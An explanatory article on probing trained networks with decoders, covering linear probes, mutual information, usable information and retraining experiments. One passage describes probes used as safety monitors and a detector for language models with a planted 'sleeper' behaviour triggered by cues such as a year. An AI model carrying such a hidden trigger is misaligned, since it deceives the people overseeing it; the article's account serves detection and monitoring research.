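# Probing trained networks with decoders: what decoding accuracy shows about information, and where it misleads

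## What a decoding experiment is

A decoder is a classifier trained to recover a chosen variable from a set of signals. In research on artificial neural networks, the signals usually come from a network that has already learned another task, and the variable is something the network was never given as a label. For example, researchers might train a decoder to recover each word's part of speech from a network that learned to rate film reviews. When the decoder is accurate on data it wasn't trained on, researchers often conclude that the network "knows" the variable. How well the accuracy supports that conclusion depends on which signals the decoder received and what the researchers compared its accuracy with.

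### Networks, activations and frozen weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The input is a list of numbers that stands for a picture, a sentence or a sensor reading. The first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, sums the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, and the last layer produces the output, such as a class label, a next word or an action. The numbers that the intermediate layers compute for an input are called the network's activations, or its representation of that input.

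A decoding experiment normally starts after training has adjusted the network's weights until its outputs are good. The experimenter freezes the weights, so the experiment cannot change them, and runs the network on new inputs to record its activations. A decoder that reads the activations of a frozen network is called a probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, which measure the temperature at many places at once without changing what they measure.

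### The procedure

The experimenter first picks the hidden variable, a quantity that they know for every case but that the network never received as a label. They then choose which layer's signals to read and when to read them. Finally, they collect labelled cases, split them into training and test sets, fit the decoder on the training set and score it on the test set.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) reports an ordinary decoding experiment. The hidden variable is whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The signals are activations from three openly available language models, recorded at four depths, at the last token of the sentence (a token is a word or a piece of one) and at three points in the text that the model then generates. A standard split divides the 10,662 labelled sentences into 8,530 for training, 1,066 for validation and 1,066 for testing.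 Khatri fits each decoder on the training sentences, stops when its loss on the validation sentences no longer falls, and then scores it on the test sentences. The accuracies range from 74% to 87%, depending on the decoder and the position.

A decoder with thousands of adjustable weights can fit its training cases by memorising them, so only its accuracy on held-out cases shows whether it found a relation that carries over. Where data are scarce, as in brain imaging, researchers use cross-validation, in which they divide the data several times so that every case is used for testing at some point, then pool the results. Near-copies must also stay on the same side of the split. One experiment in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) groups trials by their source passage before dividing them into five parts, so that no passage appears in both the training and test sets.

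A harder test uses held-out cases of a different kind from the training cases. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They shared no prompts between training, validation and test data, and they made every test set differ in distribution from the training and validation data, for instance by testing on very long prompts after training on short ones. Probes that did well on short prompts often failed on long ones, so a held-out score should be read as a measure of performance on the particular population of cases tested.

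The score is often accuracy, the share of held-out cases that the decoder gets right. For yes-or-no variables, many studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that the decoder scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

Even with frozen weights, the same sentence can produce slightly different activations on two runs, because rounding on graphics processors depends on the number format and on how many inputs the hardware handles at once. Khatri measured the effect on probes and found that, for those reading the end of the prompt, accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons, so this noise rarely matters when interpreting a result. The effect can be larger for text that the model generates, because a rounding difference can change a word and hence everything after it.

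### The linear probe

The most common decoder is the linear probe. Given the activations *h* of one layer, it computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where *W* is a table of weights with one row for each possible value of the hidden variable, and *b* holds one constant for each value. To score a value, the probe multiplies every activation by the matching weight in that value's row, adds up the products and adds the constant. Softmax then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities: it replaces each score sᵢ with exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), so that all the results are positive and sum to one. The probe's guess is the value with the highest probability.

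Fitting the probe means choosing *W* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(true value) over the training cases. This loss is large for a confident wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one. Alain and Bengio note that the problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a false minimum. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore seldom due to bad luck in training.

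When there are two possible values, a linear probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary and predicts one value on each side. A multilayer decoder can learn curved boundaries because it has one or more layers of nonlinear units between *h* and the scores. Khatri's multilayer decoders had one or three such layers of 256 units each. Researchers have long disagreed about whether decoders should be allowed to learn curved boundaries.

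### A toy case

Language models are hard to reason about, so a small invented example helps. At the start of each round, a fair coin sets a hidden bit *z* to 0 or 1. A network then receives three cues, one after another. Each cue is 0 or 1 and matches *z* with probability 0.8, independently of the other cues. After the third cue, the network goes left or right. It earns a reward for going left if *z* is 0 or right if *z* is 1. Training adjusts the weights to increase the reward, and the network never receives *z* as an input or a label.

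The network is recurrent: it reads a sequence one item at a time and carries its activations forward. At step *t* it combines the new cue xₜ with the activations from the step before,

hₜ = tanh(Axₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + c)

where *A*, *U* and *c* are learned weights and the function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. A final layer turns h₃ into the action. (Papers on recurrent networks call hₜ the "hidden state", which invites confusion. The hidden variable in this case is *z*; hₜ is a list of activations.)

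A decoder could be trained to predict either the bit *z* or the belief, which is the probability that *z* is 1 given the cues so far. After each cue, Bayes' rule updates the belief by multiplying the old probability of each value of *z* by the chance of seeing that cue if *z* had that value, then rescaling the two results so that they sum to one. The belief contains all the information in the cues that is relevant to choosing the best action, but training doesn't require the network to compute it explicitly.

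Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) ran full-scale experiments of this sort in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. They trained recurrent networks to act in simulated mazes and on a simulated mountain, with only partial observations of the environment's state. At intervals during training, they estimated the mutual information between the activations and the correct belief, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The estimate rose during training for features of the environment that mattered to the choice of action and fell for irrelevant features. Their estimator is a trained network that gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so, like a decoder, it depends on a successful fit.

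### Inputs, activations and outputs

In the toy case, a decoder can read the three cues, the activations h₃ or the action, and each choice tests something different. Decoding from the cues tests whether the network's input contained information about *z*. No decoder can recover *z* from the noisy cues every time, and none can recover it from h₃ more accurately than the best possible decoder of the cues. Decoding from the activations tests whether the network has kept *z* in a form that this decoder can read. Decoding from the action tests whether *z* can be recovered from the network's behaviour.

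A decoder can do better on a network's activations than on its inputs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes that separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. On the XSTest prompt collection, the best classifier that read only the text reached an AUROC of 0.728, while probes on the activations of four language models reached between 0.878 and 0.931. The models computed those activations from the same text, so the information the probes used must have been in the text, in a form that the text classifier did not pick up. Usable information, a measure of what a given class of decoders can extract, makes this idea precise. Some of the probes' advantage was specific to XSTest, since their lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on prompts that other people had written by a different method.

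*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* compares what a probe can decode from a language model's activations with what the model outputs. The researchers inject one of nine sentences into the activations. A nine-way linear probe then predicts from a later layer which sentence was injected, and the model answers the same question by picking a label from 1 to 9. The two scores can differ, because the probe may decode information from the activations that the model's answer doesn't report.

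### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists decoded brains before anyone decoded artificial networks in this way. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex*, showed that they could identify the category of object a person was viewing, such as faces or houses, from patterns of brain activity, even after excluding the regions that responded most strongly to that category. Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, then trained a linear decoder on activity in 400 small volumes of visual cortex to tell which of eight orientations of a striped pattern a person was looking at. Its typical error on held-out trials was between 18 and 31 degrees in four people, compared with about 53 for guessing.

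They also gave the same kind of decoder the raw pixels of the patterns, and it failed because orientation is not a weighted sum of pixel values. The linear decoder succeeded once they passed the patterns through nonlinear orientation filters, roughly like those in the visual cortex. In *Decoding Patterns of Human Brain Activity*, Tong and Pratte (2012) later gave a reason to keep decoders linear: a sufficiently complex decoder could find a cartoon face in the activity of the retina, which has no face detectors, by detecting the face itself.

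Several groups began applying the technique to artificial networks around 2016, according to *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021). Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to the layers of image classifiers and had each probe predict the image's class. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, probe error fell at nearly every step, from 99% at the raw image to 31% at the last block of layers. Training had directly pushed only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable.

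In language research, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used decoders to choose between hypotheses about how a recurrent network does arithmetic, in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*. The network read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and had to give the result. A network that kept a running total would hold 6 after reading the 3, whereas one that worked bracket by bracket would hold −1. Linear decoders, which they called diagnostic classifiers, tracked the running total far better. On long expressions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the running total and 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values. The match was imperfect, and the running-total account fitted expressions that nested to the right badly.

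By 2021, researchers had published many probing studies and many criticisms of them. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's review from that year, set out the framework formally and collected objections to its missing baselines, its choice of classifier and its reliance on correlation.

Probes have since come into use as monitors too. A probe reuses activations that the model already computes, so it adds little computation, and findings by Kramár and colleagues informed misuse probes that Google runs on Gemini for its users. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends probes for auditing a model for sensitive information and for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can then test. It describes a detector for models with a planted "sleeper" behaviour, which appears only in response to a trigger such as a certain year.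 A single direction in the activations, derived from simple yes-or-no prompts unrelated to the trigger, identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. That may be enough for a monitor, but understanding how the network works requires more than a high score.

### What people take accuracy to show

Belinkov found that authors read good probing results as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining them. These words cover four claims, and the toy case can illustrate each one with a probe that recovers *z* from h₃ well above chance.

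1. The variable is recoverable. Some decoder can get *z* from h₃ more often than guessing would.
2. The variable is easy to recover. A simple decoder will do, so a later layer of the network could plausibly extract *z* as well.
3. Training put it there. The network came to carry *z* because of what it learned, and the same network with random weights would not have passed the cues along just as legibly.
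4. The network uses it. The action depends on the information about *z* that the probe found. A network could fail this condition and still give the probe a high score, for example by retaining all three cues in h₃ and choosing its action from the last one alone.

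## What decoding accuracy measures

Researchers who decode a variable from a layer usually say that the layer carries information about it. Claude Shannon defined information exactly in 1948, and a decoder's score can serve as an estimate of information in his sense. But by his definition, no layer ever carries more information about the variable than the raw input does. More recent definitions therefore take the decoder's limits into account.

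### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y and p(y) is the probability of each. The quantity −log₂ p(y) expresses how surprising the value y is. It is zero if y was certain, one bit if y had a probability of one half, and two bits for one quarter. Entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, because its outcome is rarely a surprise.

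An observer who sees a second variable X can replace p(y) with p(y|x), the probability of y given what they saw. The average surprise that remains is the conditional entropy,

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y|x)

and mutual information is the amount by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It is zero if X and Y are independent, and it equals H(Y) if X settles Y completely.

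### The best attainable score

In the toy case, the hidden bit *z* comes from a fair coin, so its entropy is 1 bit. Suppose each cue is now right with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8. After one cue, the best guess is the value the cue shows, which is right 70% of the time. The remaining entropy is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.881 bits, so the cue provides 0.119 bits.

With three independent cues, the best guess is the majority. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The remaining entropy depends on whether the cues agree. All three agree in 37% of rounds, and the value they show is then correct with probability 0.343/0.370 = 0.927, which leaves 0.377 bits. In the other 63%, two opposing cues cancel out, which leaves 0.881 bits, the same as after a single cue. The average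 is 0.695 bits, so three cues provide 1 − 0.695 = 0.305 bits of information.

No decoder can exceed 78.4% accuracy. Even the best one errs when most of the cues are wrong, because the cues don't show which rounds those are. A probe that recovers *z* from the network's activations 78% of the time is therefore nearly optimal, even though the score may look mediocre. The ceiling is easy to calculate in this toy case. For real sentences or images, nobody knows p(y|x), so a score of 78% could be close to the ceiling or far below it.

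Accuracy and bits can also disagree about which input is more informative:

| What the decoder receives | Best accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One cue | 70% | 0.119 bits |
| Two cues | 70% | 0.219 bits |
| Three cues | 78.4% | 0.305 bits |
| A signal that shows *z* without error in 35% of rounds and is blank in the rest | 67.5% | 0.350 bits |

The second cue adds a tenth of a bit of information but doesn't improve accuracy. If it agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, either guess is equally likely to be right. The second cue does change how confident the observer can be, since two agreeing cues are right 84% of the time. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it depends only on which value is more probable. The occasional perfect signal has the lowest accuracy but provides the most information. The three cues are better for someone who must act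 in every round, while the signal is better for someone who can wait until they are certain.

### From a decoder's loss to bits

Although p(y|x) is unknown for a real network, a decoder supplies an estimate of it, q(y|x). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing should be understood as an attempt to estimate mutual information, and they showed how the decoder's cross-entropy loss provides a bound. Measured in bits, the expected loss on new cases splits into two parts:

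H_q(Y|X) = H(Y|X) + average KL(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x))

The first part is the uncertainty that no decoder could remove. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss is therefore at least H(Y|X), and it follows that

I(X;Y) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|X)

A decoder can show that at least so many bits are present, but it can't show that there are no more.

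Suppose a decoder guesses the majority of the three cues and always gives that answer a probability of 78.4%. Its loss is 0.753 bits, so the cues contain at least 0.247 bits. It misses the other 0.058 bits because it gives the same probability to unanimous and split votes. A second decoder makes the same guesses but assigns each a probability of 99%. Its accuracy is still the best attainable, but its loss is 1.446 bits, which gives a lower bound of −0.446 bits. That bound is true but uninformative. Reporting information in bits therefore requires checking the decoder's probabilities as well as its guesses.

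The bound applies to the expected loss, but an experimenter can only measure the average loss on a finite test set. If that average is low by chance, the estimate can exceed the true mutual information. H(Y) is usually an estimate too, based on label frequencies.

Comparing two inputs is riskier still, because the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on the difference in information. Pimentel and colleagues decoded parts of speech in eleven languages from two models: BERT, which gives each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence, and fastText, which gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. In English, the parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which 0.23 remained after decoding from BERT's vectors and 0.39 after decoding from fastText's. BERT's vectors should never contain less information about part of speech, because they identify the word and also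 reflect its context. But the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower than for fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of fitting the decoders with limited data.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose that a layer computes its activations f(X) from an input X. The data processing inequality states that, for any function f,

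I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Anyone with a good decoder for f(X) can decode equally well from X by computing f first and then applying the decoder. The best possible loss from X is therefore at least as low as the best possible loss from f(X). The same applies at each layer, so no layer has more mutual information with Y than the layer before it or the raw input. In the toy case, a network whose action follows the majority passes on 0.247 of the 0.305 bits in the cues.

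The billions of words used to train a language model add no information in Shannon's sense, because the definition of mutual information uses the true probabilities, as if the observer already knew them. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, list this among the ways in which Shannon's theory conflicts with intuitions about machine learning.

For language models, the inequality is often an equality. If every sentence produces different activations, the activations identify the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this for BERT. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar property for the standard design of text-generating models. If the initial weights are random, then with probability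 one, no two prompts have the same final activations at the last token, before training or after any finite number of training steps. They also made about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 real prompts and found no two with the same activations in any model or layer they tested.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small. The algorithm tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the activations match. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average, while trying the candidates in random order took over an hour. A follow-up, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), describes the problem as having a single correct answer and says the only difficulty is computing it.

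A layer contains exactly as much information about sentiment as the prompt does. The same is true of every other property of the prompt, even in a network with random weights. Probing was supposed to find out whether a layer contains such information, but the answer doesn't show what the network has learned. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representations.

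Ivanova and colleagues report that neuroscientists had met the same difficulty, under the name "decoding from the retina". Tong and Pratte's cartoon face is one example. Everything a person can recognise by sight must be recoverable from the retina's activity, because the rest of the visual system has no other source of visual information. With unlimited decoders, accuracy can therefore only stay the same or fall from one stage of processing to the next.

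Limited decoders often become more accurate at deeper layers of a network. Alain and Bengio's linear probes, for example, made fewer errors at nearly every step through ResNet-50. The amount of information about the image's class that a linear probe could extract increased along the way, even though the Shannon information about the class can't have.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of the information about a target Y that an observer can extract with a limited set of decoders. This set is called the predictive family V. Each decoder f in V takes either an input x or no input, written ∅, and returns a probability for every value of Y. All the linear probes on a given layer form one such family.

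The family V must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance, which means the observer can always ignore the input. If some member of V gives certain probabilities for one input, V must also contain a member that gives those same probabilities for every input, and when there is no input. Linear probes meet this condition because setting all the weights in *W* to zero leaves only the constants *b*, which can be chosen to give any probabilities the probe could have given.

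The uncertainty that remains for an observer restricted to V is the lowest expected loss that the family can reach or approach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here "inf" stands for that lowest value and E for the average over the true distribution of cases. Without an input, the corresponding quantity is

H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

and usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

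I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. For any smaller family, it is zero when X and Y are independent, and optional ignorance ensures that it is never negative. Unlike mutual information, it depends on direction, since Y may be easy to predict from X while X is hard to predict from Y. If V consists of linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed size, usable information is the share of variance explained by a linear regression, multiplied by the variance of Y.

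Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with, say, the message's topic. But if V, the set of allowed decoders, contains only ordinary methods for processing language, the encrypted text provides almost no usable information about the topic. Decryption raises the usable information from about zero to the amount the plain text provides, without adding any Shannon information.

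A layer can increase the information that a linear probe can use. For example, if the hidden variable is whether two fair coins match, the coins together determine the answer, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. But neither coin alone gives any information about the answer, and a linear probe can only add up their separate contributions. It achieves its lowest loss by always giving each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. If a layer then computes a unit that is active only when the coins match, a linear probe on that unit can extract the full bit.

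People use decoding accuracy to support claims that a variable is recoverable or that it is easy to recover. A variable is recoverable if its usable information is above zero for some family of decoders, however powerful, and easy to recover if this holds for a small family, such as linear probes.

The difference between the two measures also appears in real data. Xu and colleagues tested their measure on videos of two handwritten digits that moved according to fixed rules. Every pair of frames had the same Shannon mutual information, so mutual information could not help put shuffled frames back in order. When they limited the observer to a certain kind of image-predicting neural network, frames that were close together generally shared more information than distant ones, and the method could recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

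Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, found that neurons further along the rat visual pathway carried less information about an image overall, but more that a linear decoder could use to identify objects. They recorded from 771 neurons or small clusters of neurons in 26 anaesthetised rats. The typical neuron in the primary visual cortex provided about 0.12 bits about which of 230 images the rat was shown. In area LL, the furthest along the pathway that they studied, the figure was about 0.06 bits, mainly because the neurons there responded less to brightness. Yet when a linear decoder had to tell apart two objects of similar brightness from many different views, it extracted about four times as much information from a neuron in LL as from one in the primary visual cortex. Neurons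 in LL carried more information about the objects' identity, and a linear decoder could read a larger share of it. These figures are for single neurons, so they don't give the total for either area.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret key into a long sequence. If the generator is strong, no algorithm can distinguish the sequence from coin flips in a feasible time. An observer with unlimited computing power would see a simple pattern where any practical observer sees noise. The paper proposes a separate measure of the structure that a limited observer can learn from data. The measure is meant for choosing training data, but it relies on the same premise, that how much information a signal contains depends on the observer.

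### What limited data can establish

Usable information is an average over all possible cases, and an experimenter has only a sample. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error. Suppose that the experimenter picks the members of V that do best on N sampled cases and calculates an estimate Î_V from those same cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

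B is an upper bound on the magnitude of the decoder's log probabilities. R is the Rademacher complexity of the decoder family, which measures how well its members can fit noise on N cases.

The term R is larger for more flexible decoder classes. A family that can memorise any set of N labels will seem to find information even in shuffled labels, and its R is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. A family that is too simple has a small R but may miss the relation between X and Y, in which case the estimate is reliable but the usable information is low. For many families R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data. The second term can also be large. With 10,000 cases, B = 5 bits and δ = 0.05, it is 0.24 bits, twice what a single cue provides in the toy case. The bound covers the worst case, though, and actual errors are usually smaller.

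Researchers usually score a decoder on cases it wasn't fitted to. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to train one model with the input and another with an empty input, then compare their losses on held-out cases. The paper applies this to sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The language model T5-base extracted 0.969 bits about the answer from the full pairs, and 0.289 bits when given only the words the two sentences shared. Such estimates can fall slightly below zero even though the true value can't, so Zhang and colleagues treat anything under 0.01 bits as zero.

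Testing on held-out cases prevents memorisation from inflating a decoder's accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that training has found the best decoder in the family. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) acknowledge in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that with a family as large as a language model, researchers have to assume that training has found the best one. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate will tend to be too low.

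### What a score refers to

Usable information describes the best decoder in a family, and a decoder fitted to only twenty examples may perform much worse. Pimentel and Cotterell's Bayesian mutual information instead measures what a decoder can extract after seeing a particular training set, and it can be negative. As the training set grows, it approaches the usable information of the decoder's family, or Shannon's mutual information if the family includes the true probabilities.

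How much a representation helps a decoder depends on the amount of training data. In experiments with training sets ranging from a single example to whole collections of annotated text, BERT's vectors hurt decoders that had little data for labelling the grammatical relation between two words. The decoders overfitted the long vectors and would have done better without them, whereas fastText's vectors helped even then. With enough English data, the best context-dependent models did better than fastText. Two experimenters, one with a few hundred labels and the other with a hundred thousand, could therefore correctly rank the same representations in opposite orders.

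Decoding accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the toy case's hidden bit is 0 in 90% of rounds and the decoder sees one cue, which is still right 70% of the time. The best accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but only because the decoder can now ignore the cue and always answer 0. The information in the cue drops from 0.119 to 0.044 bits.

Decoding accuracy depends on the class of decoder. Xu and colleagues examined representations that other researchers' methods had trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of neural networks. The methods worked against that family, but other families could usually extract more information about the attribute. A claim that the attribute "is not in the representation" may therefore hold only for the decoders tested.

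Frey and Ethayarajh point out that bits provide a common scale for comparing decoder families, data distributions or ways of processing an input, as long as the others stay fixed. If two of these change at once, as when comparing a linear probe on one network with a multilayer decoder on another, we can't tell which change made the difference. Researchers have also extended the measure to single cases and to what one input adds to another.

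A decoding score therefore depends on the variable, the data distribution, the decoder class and the training set. Khatri's best probes, for example, reached 87% with one set of labels, one collection of film reviews, one kind of decoder and one training set. The same activations could give a different score if any of these changed.

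## Training a decoder with the network's own architecture on chosen inputs

An experimenter who wants a decoding score has to choose a class of decoders, and the theory of usable information doesn't specify which. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) advises choosing it for reasons external to the theory. Interest in a particular kind of network is one such reason. If the studied network is recurrent and has 128 units, the decoder class can be all the functions such a network can compute. The score then estimates how well a network of that kind could recover the hidden variable from its inputs if trained to.

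A same-architecture decoder has the same design as the original network but is trained from scratch, with labels, to predict the hidden variable. It receives the original network's inputs rather than its activations. Experimenters mainly use these decoders to find out which parts of the input are enough to recover the variable. They train one decoder on everything the network receives and others on parts of it.

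### The protocol

1. Copy the architecture, but replace the output layer with one that has an output for each value of the hidden variable. In the toy case, the layer that chooses left or right becomes a layer that gives the probabilities of *z* = 0 and *z* = 1.
2. Choose a subset of the inputs and withhold the rest from every training and test case.
3. Start from fresh random weights and train the copy on the hidden variable's labels.
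4. Score it on held-out cases with the same inputs withheld.
5. Repeat for each subset with the same cases, the same amount of tuning and several random seeds.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes using almost the same steps to check datasets. If a decoder succeeds without an input that the task is supposed to require, the dataset contains a shortcut.

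Random starting weights are appropriate when the original network learned its task from scratch. If it started from a pretrained language model, the copies should start from the same pretrained weights, because a randomly initialized network can't learn English from a few thousand labels. The copies' scores then measure what the pretraining and the labels together make possible.

Withholding an input must not change the decoder's architecture, or a lower score could be due to a smaller network. The experimenter therefore fills the input's place with a constant, such as zero or the average colour of a picture, or with the same input's value from a randomly chosen trial. The second option keeps each value realistic but breaks its connection to the hidden variable. Either kind of filler can still leak information. For example, if an experimenter deletes words and adds padding to restore the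 text's length, the amount of padding shows how many words are missing.

The experimenter also needs to tune the training settings equally well for each copy. If the settings are tuned for the full input and reused for every subset, part of the difference in scores may come from the tuning. Each subset also needs several training runs, because scores vary by chance from run to run.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, followed this kind of protocol on a large scale. They used the architecture of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, and the variable to recover was the next word in a Wikipedia article. In about 100 training runs on 103 million words, they trained models from scratch on different versions of the preceding text. In each version, 512 tokens of earlier text were complete, missing or altered, and the text after them was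 intact. They measured the effect of an alteration as

(loss with altered text − loss with full text) / (loss without the earlier text − loss with full text)

The result is 0 if the alteration removed none of the earlier text's usable information and 1 if it removed all of it. When the models predicted the first 256 tokens after the altered text, shuffling all its words removed 41% of the usable information. Deleting every word except the nouns removed only 20%. Replacing the text with a passage from even earlier in the same article removed 55%, so the original text provided more than the article's topic.

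### Retraining without an input, or removing it from a trained decoder

Retraining a copy without an input tests whether the remaining inputs carry the variable. It takes less computation to blank out an input at test time, in a decoder already trained on all of them, and measure the drop in accuracy. This tests whether that decoder relied on the input. The two experiments can give very different results.

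*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New ResNet-50s trained on altered photographs classified 63.53% of the altered test photographs correctly, averaged over five runs. Most of the information about what the photographs showed had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

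Even with familiar inputs, a decoder may rely on some it doesn't need. Hooker and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset of 16 inputs that all contain noise from a common source. Only four carry information about the answer. A linear model fitted to all 16 can use the other twelve to estimate the noise and subtract it, so its accuracy soon falls when they are missing. A model refitted without them is just as accurate, because it can cancel the noise using the four informative inputs.

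O'Connor and Andreas found a similar discrepancy in text. Deleting words by part of speech considerably worsened the performance of a model trained on complete text, even though they had also trained it on padded inputs. When they retrained models on text with those words deleted, they found that most of the usable information was still there.

Testing without retraining can also make an input look less informative than it is. To check whether a benchmark of questions about images really requires the images, researchers often test a model on the text alone. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) first trained the language model Qwen2-7B on the text of some test questions, then tested it on the others. On two benchmarks, the model scored 17.9 and 13.1 points higher than it did without this training, because the questions and answer options contained patterns that it had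 not already learned but could learn.

*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) points out that retraining evaluates the retrained model, not the one that made the original predictions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that scores from retraining partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the model's quality.

### What a copy could extract and what the original holds

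Neither of these experiments examines the original network's activations. A probe does, and its score shows what those activations hold in a form the probe can read. That score can differ greatly from a copy's, which shows what a network with the same architecture could learn to extract from the input. Suppose, in the toy case with cues that are right 70% of the time, that training had rewarded the network only for repeating the third cue. If the network then discarded the first two, a probe on h₃ would recover *z* at most 70% of the time. A fresh copy trained with labels for *z* could still reach 78.4%, because its input contains all three cues.

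The best possible copy has a loss at least as low as that of any linear probe on the original network's last layer of activations. This is because the frozen original with such a probe attached has the same form as the copy, so it is one possible setting of the copy's weights. This argument can make the copy's score look like a ceiling for the original.

But training may not find the best possible copy. The original network may have learned from far more data than the experimenter has labels for, and may have developed useful features that the copy can't learn from so few examples. In that case, a probe on the original can do better than the copy. A nonlinear probe, or one that combines several layers, can also compute things that the copy's architecture can't.

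In O'Connor and Andreas's experiments, models trained with only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of the earlier text did better than models trained on all of it when predicting words more than 256 tokens after the altered text, even though deleting words can't add information. The result held across several random starts, and they suspect that the shorter text gave the models less opportunity to overfit. A copy's score is best read as showing that a network of this design can do at least this well with this much training.

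### Inputs that work together and inputs that repeat each other

The scores for single inputs may be a poor guide to how useful the inputs are in combination. Suppose A and B are fair coin flips, coded as 0 and 1, and the hidden bit is A XOR B, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. As with the two matching coins earlier, neither input alone helps predict the bit, but together they determine it. A linear decoder can't compute XOR from A and B, but a network with a nonlinear layer can easily learn to.

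In the opposite case, A and B are both exact copies of the hidden bit, so either one is enough on its own. The table gives the best possible accuracy and the information in bits for both cases, and for a third case with two separate cues that are each right 70% of the time.

| Inputs the decoder receives | Bit is A XOR B | A and B both copy the bit | A and B are separate 70% cues |
|---|---|---|---|
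| Neither | 50%, 0 bits | 50%, 0 bits | 50%, 0 bits |
| A alone | 50%, 0 bits | 100%, 1 bit | 70%, 0.119 bits |
| B alone | 50%, 0 bits | 100%, 1 bit | 70%, 0.119 bits |
| A and B | 100%, 1 bit | 100%, 1 bit | 70%, 0.219 bits |

Adding the scores for A alone and B alone gives 0 bits for XOR and 2 bits for the copies, but the true total is 1 bit in both cases. For the separate cues, the sum is slightly too high because they sometimes provide the same information.

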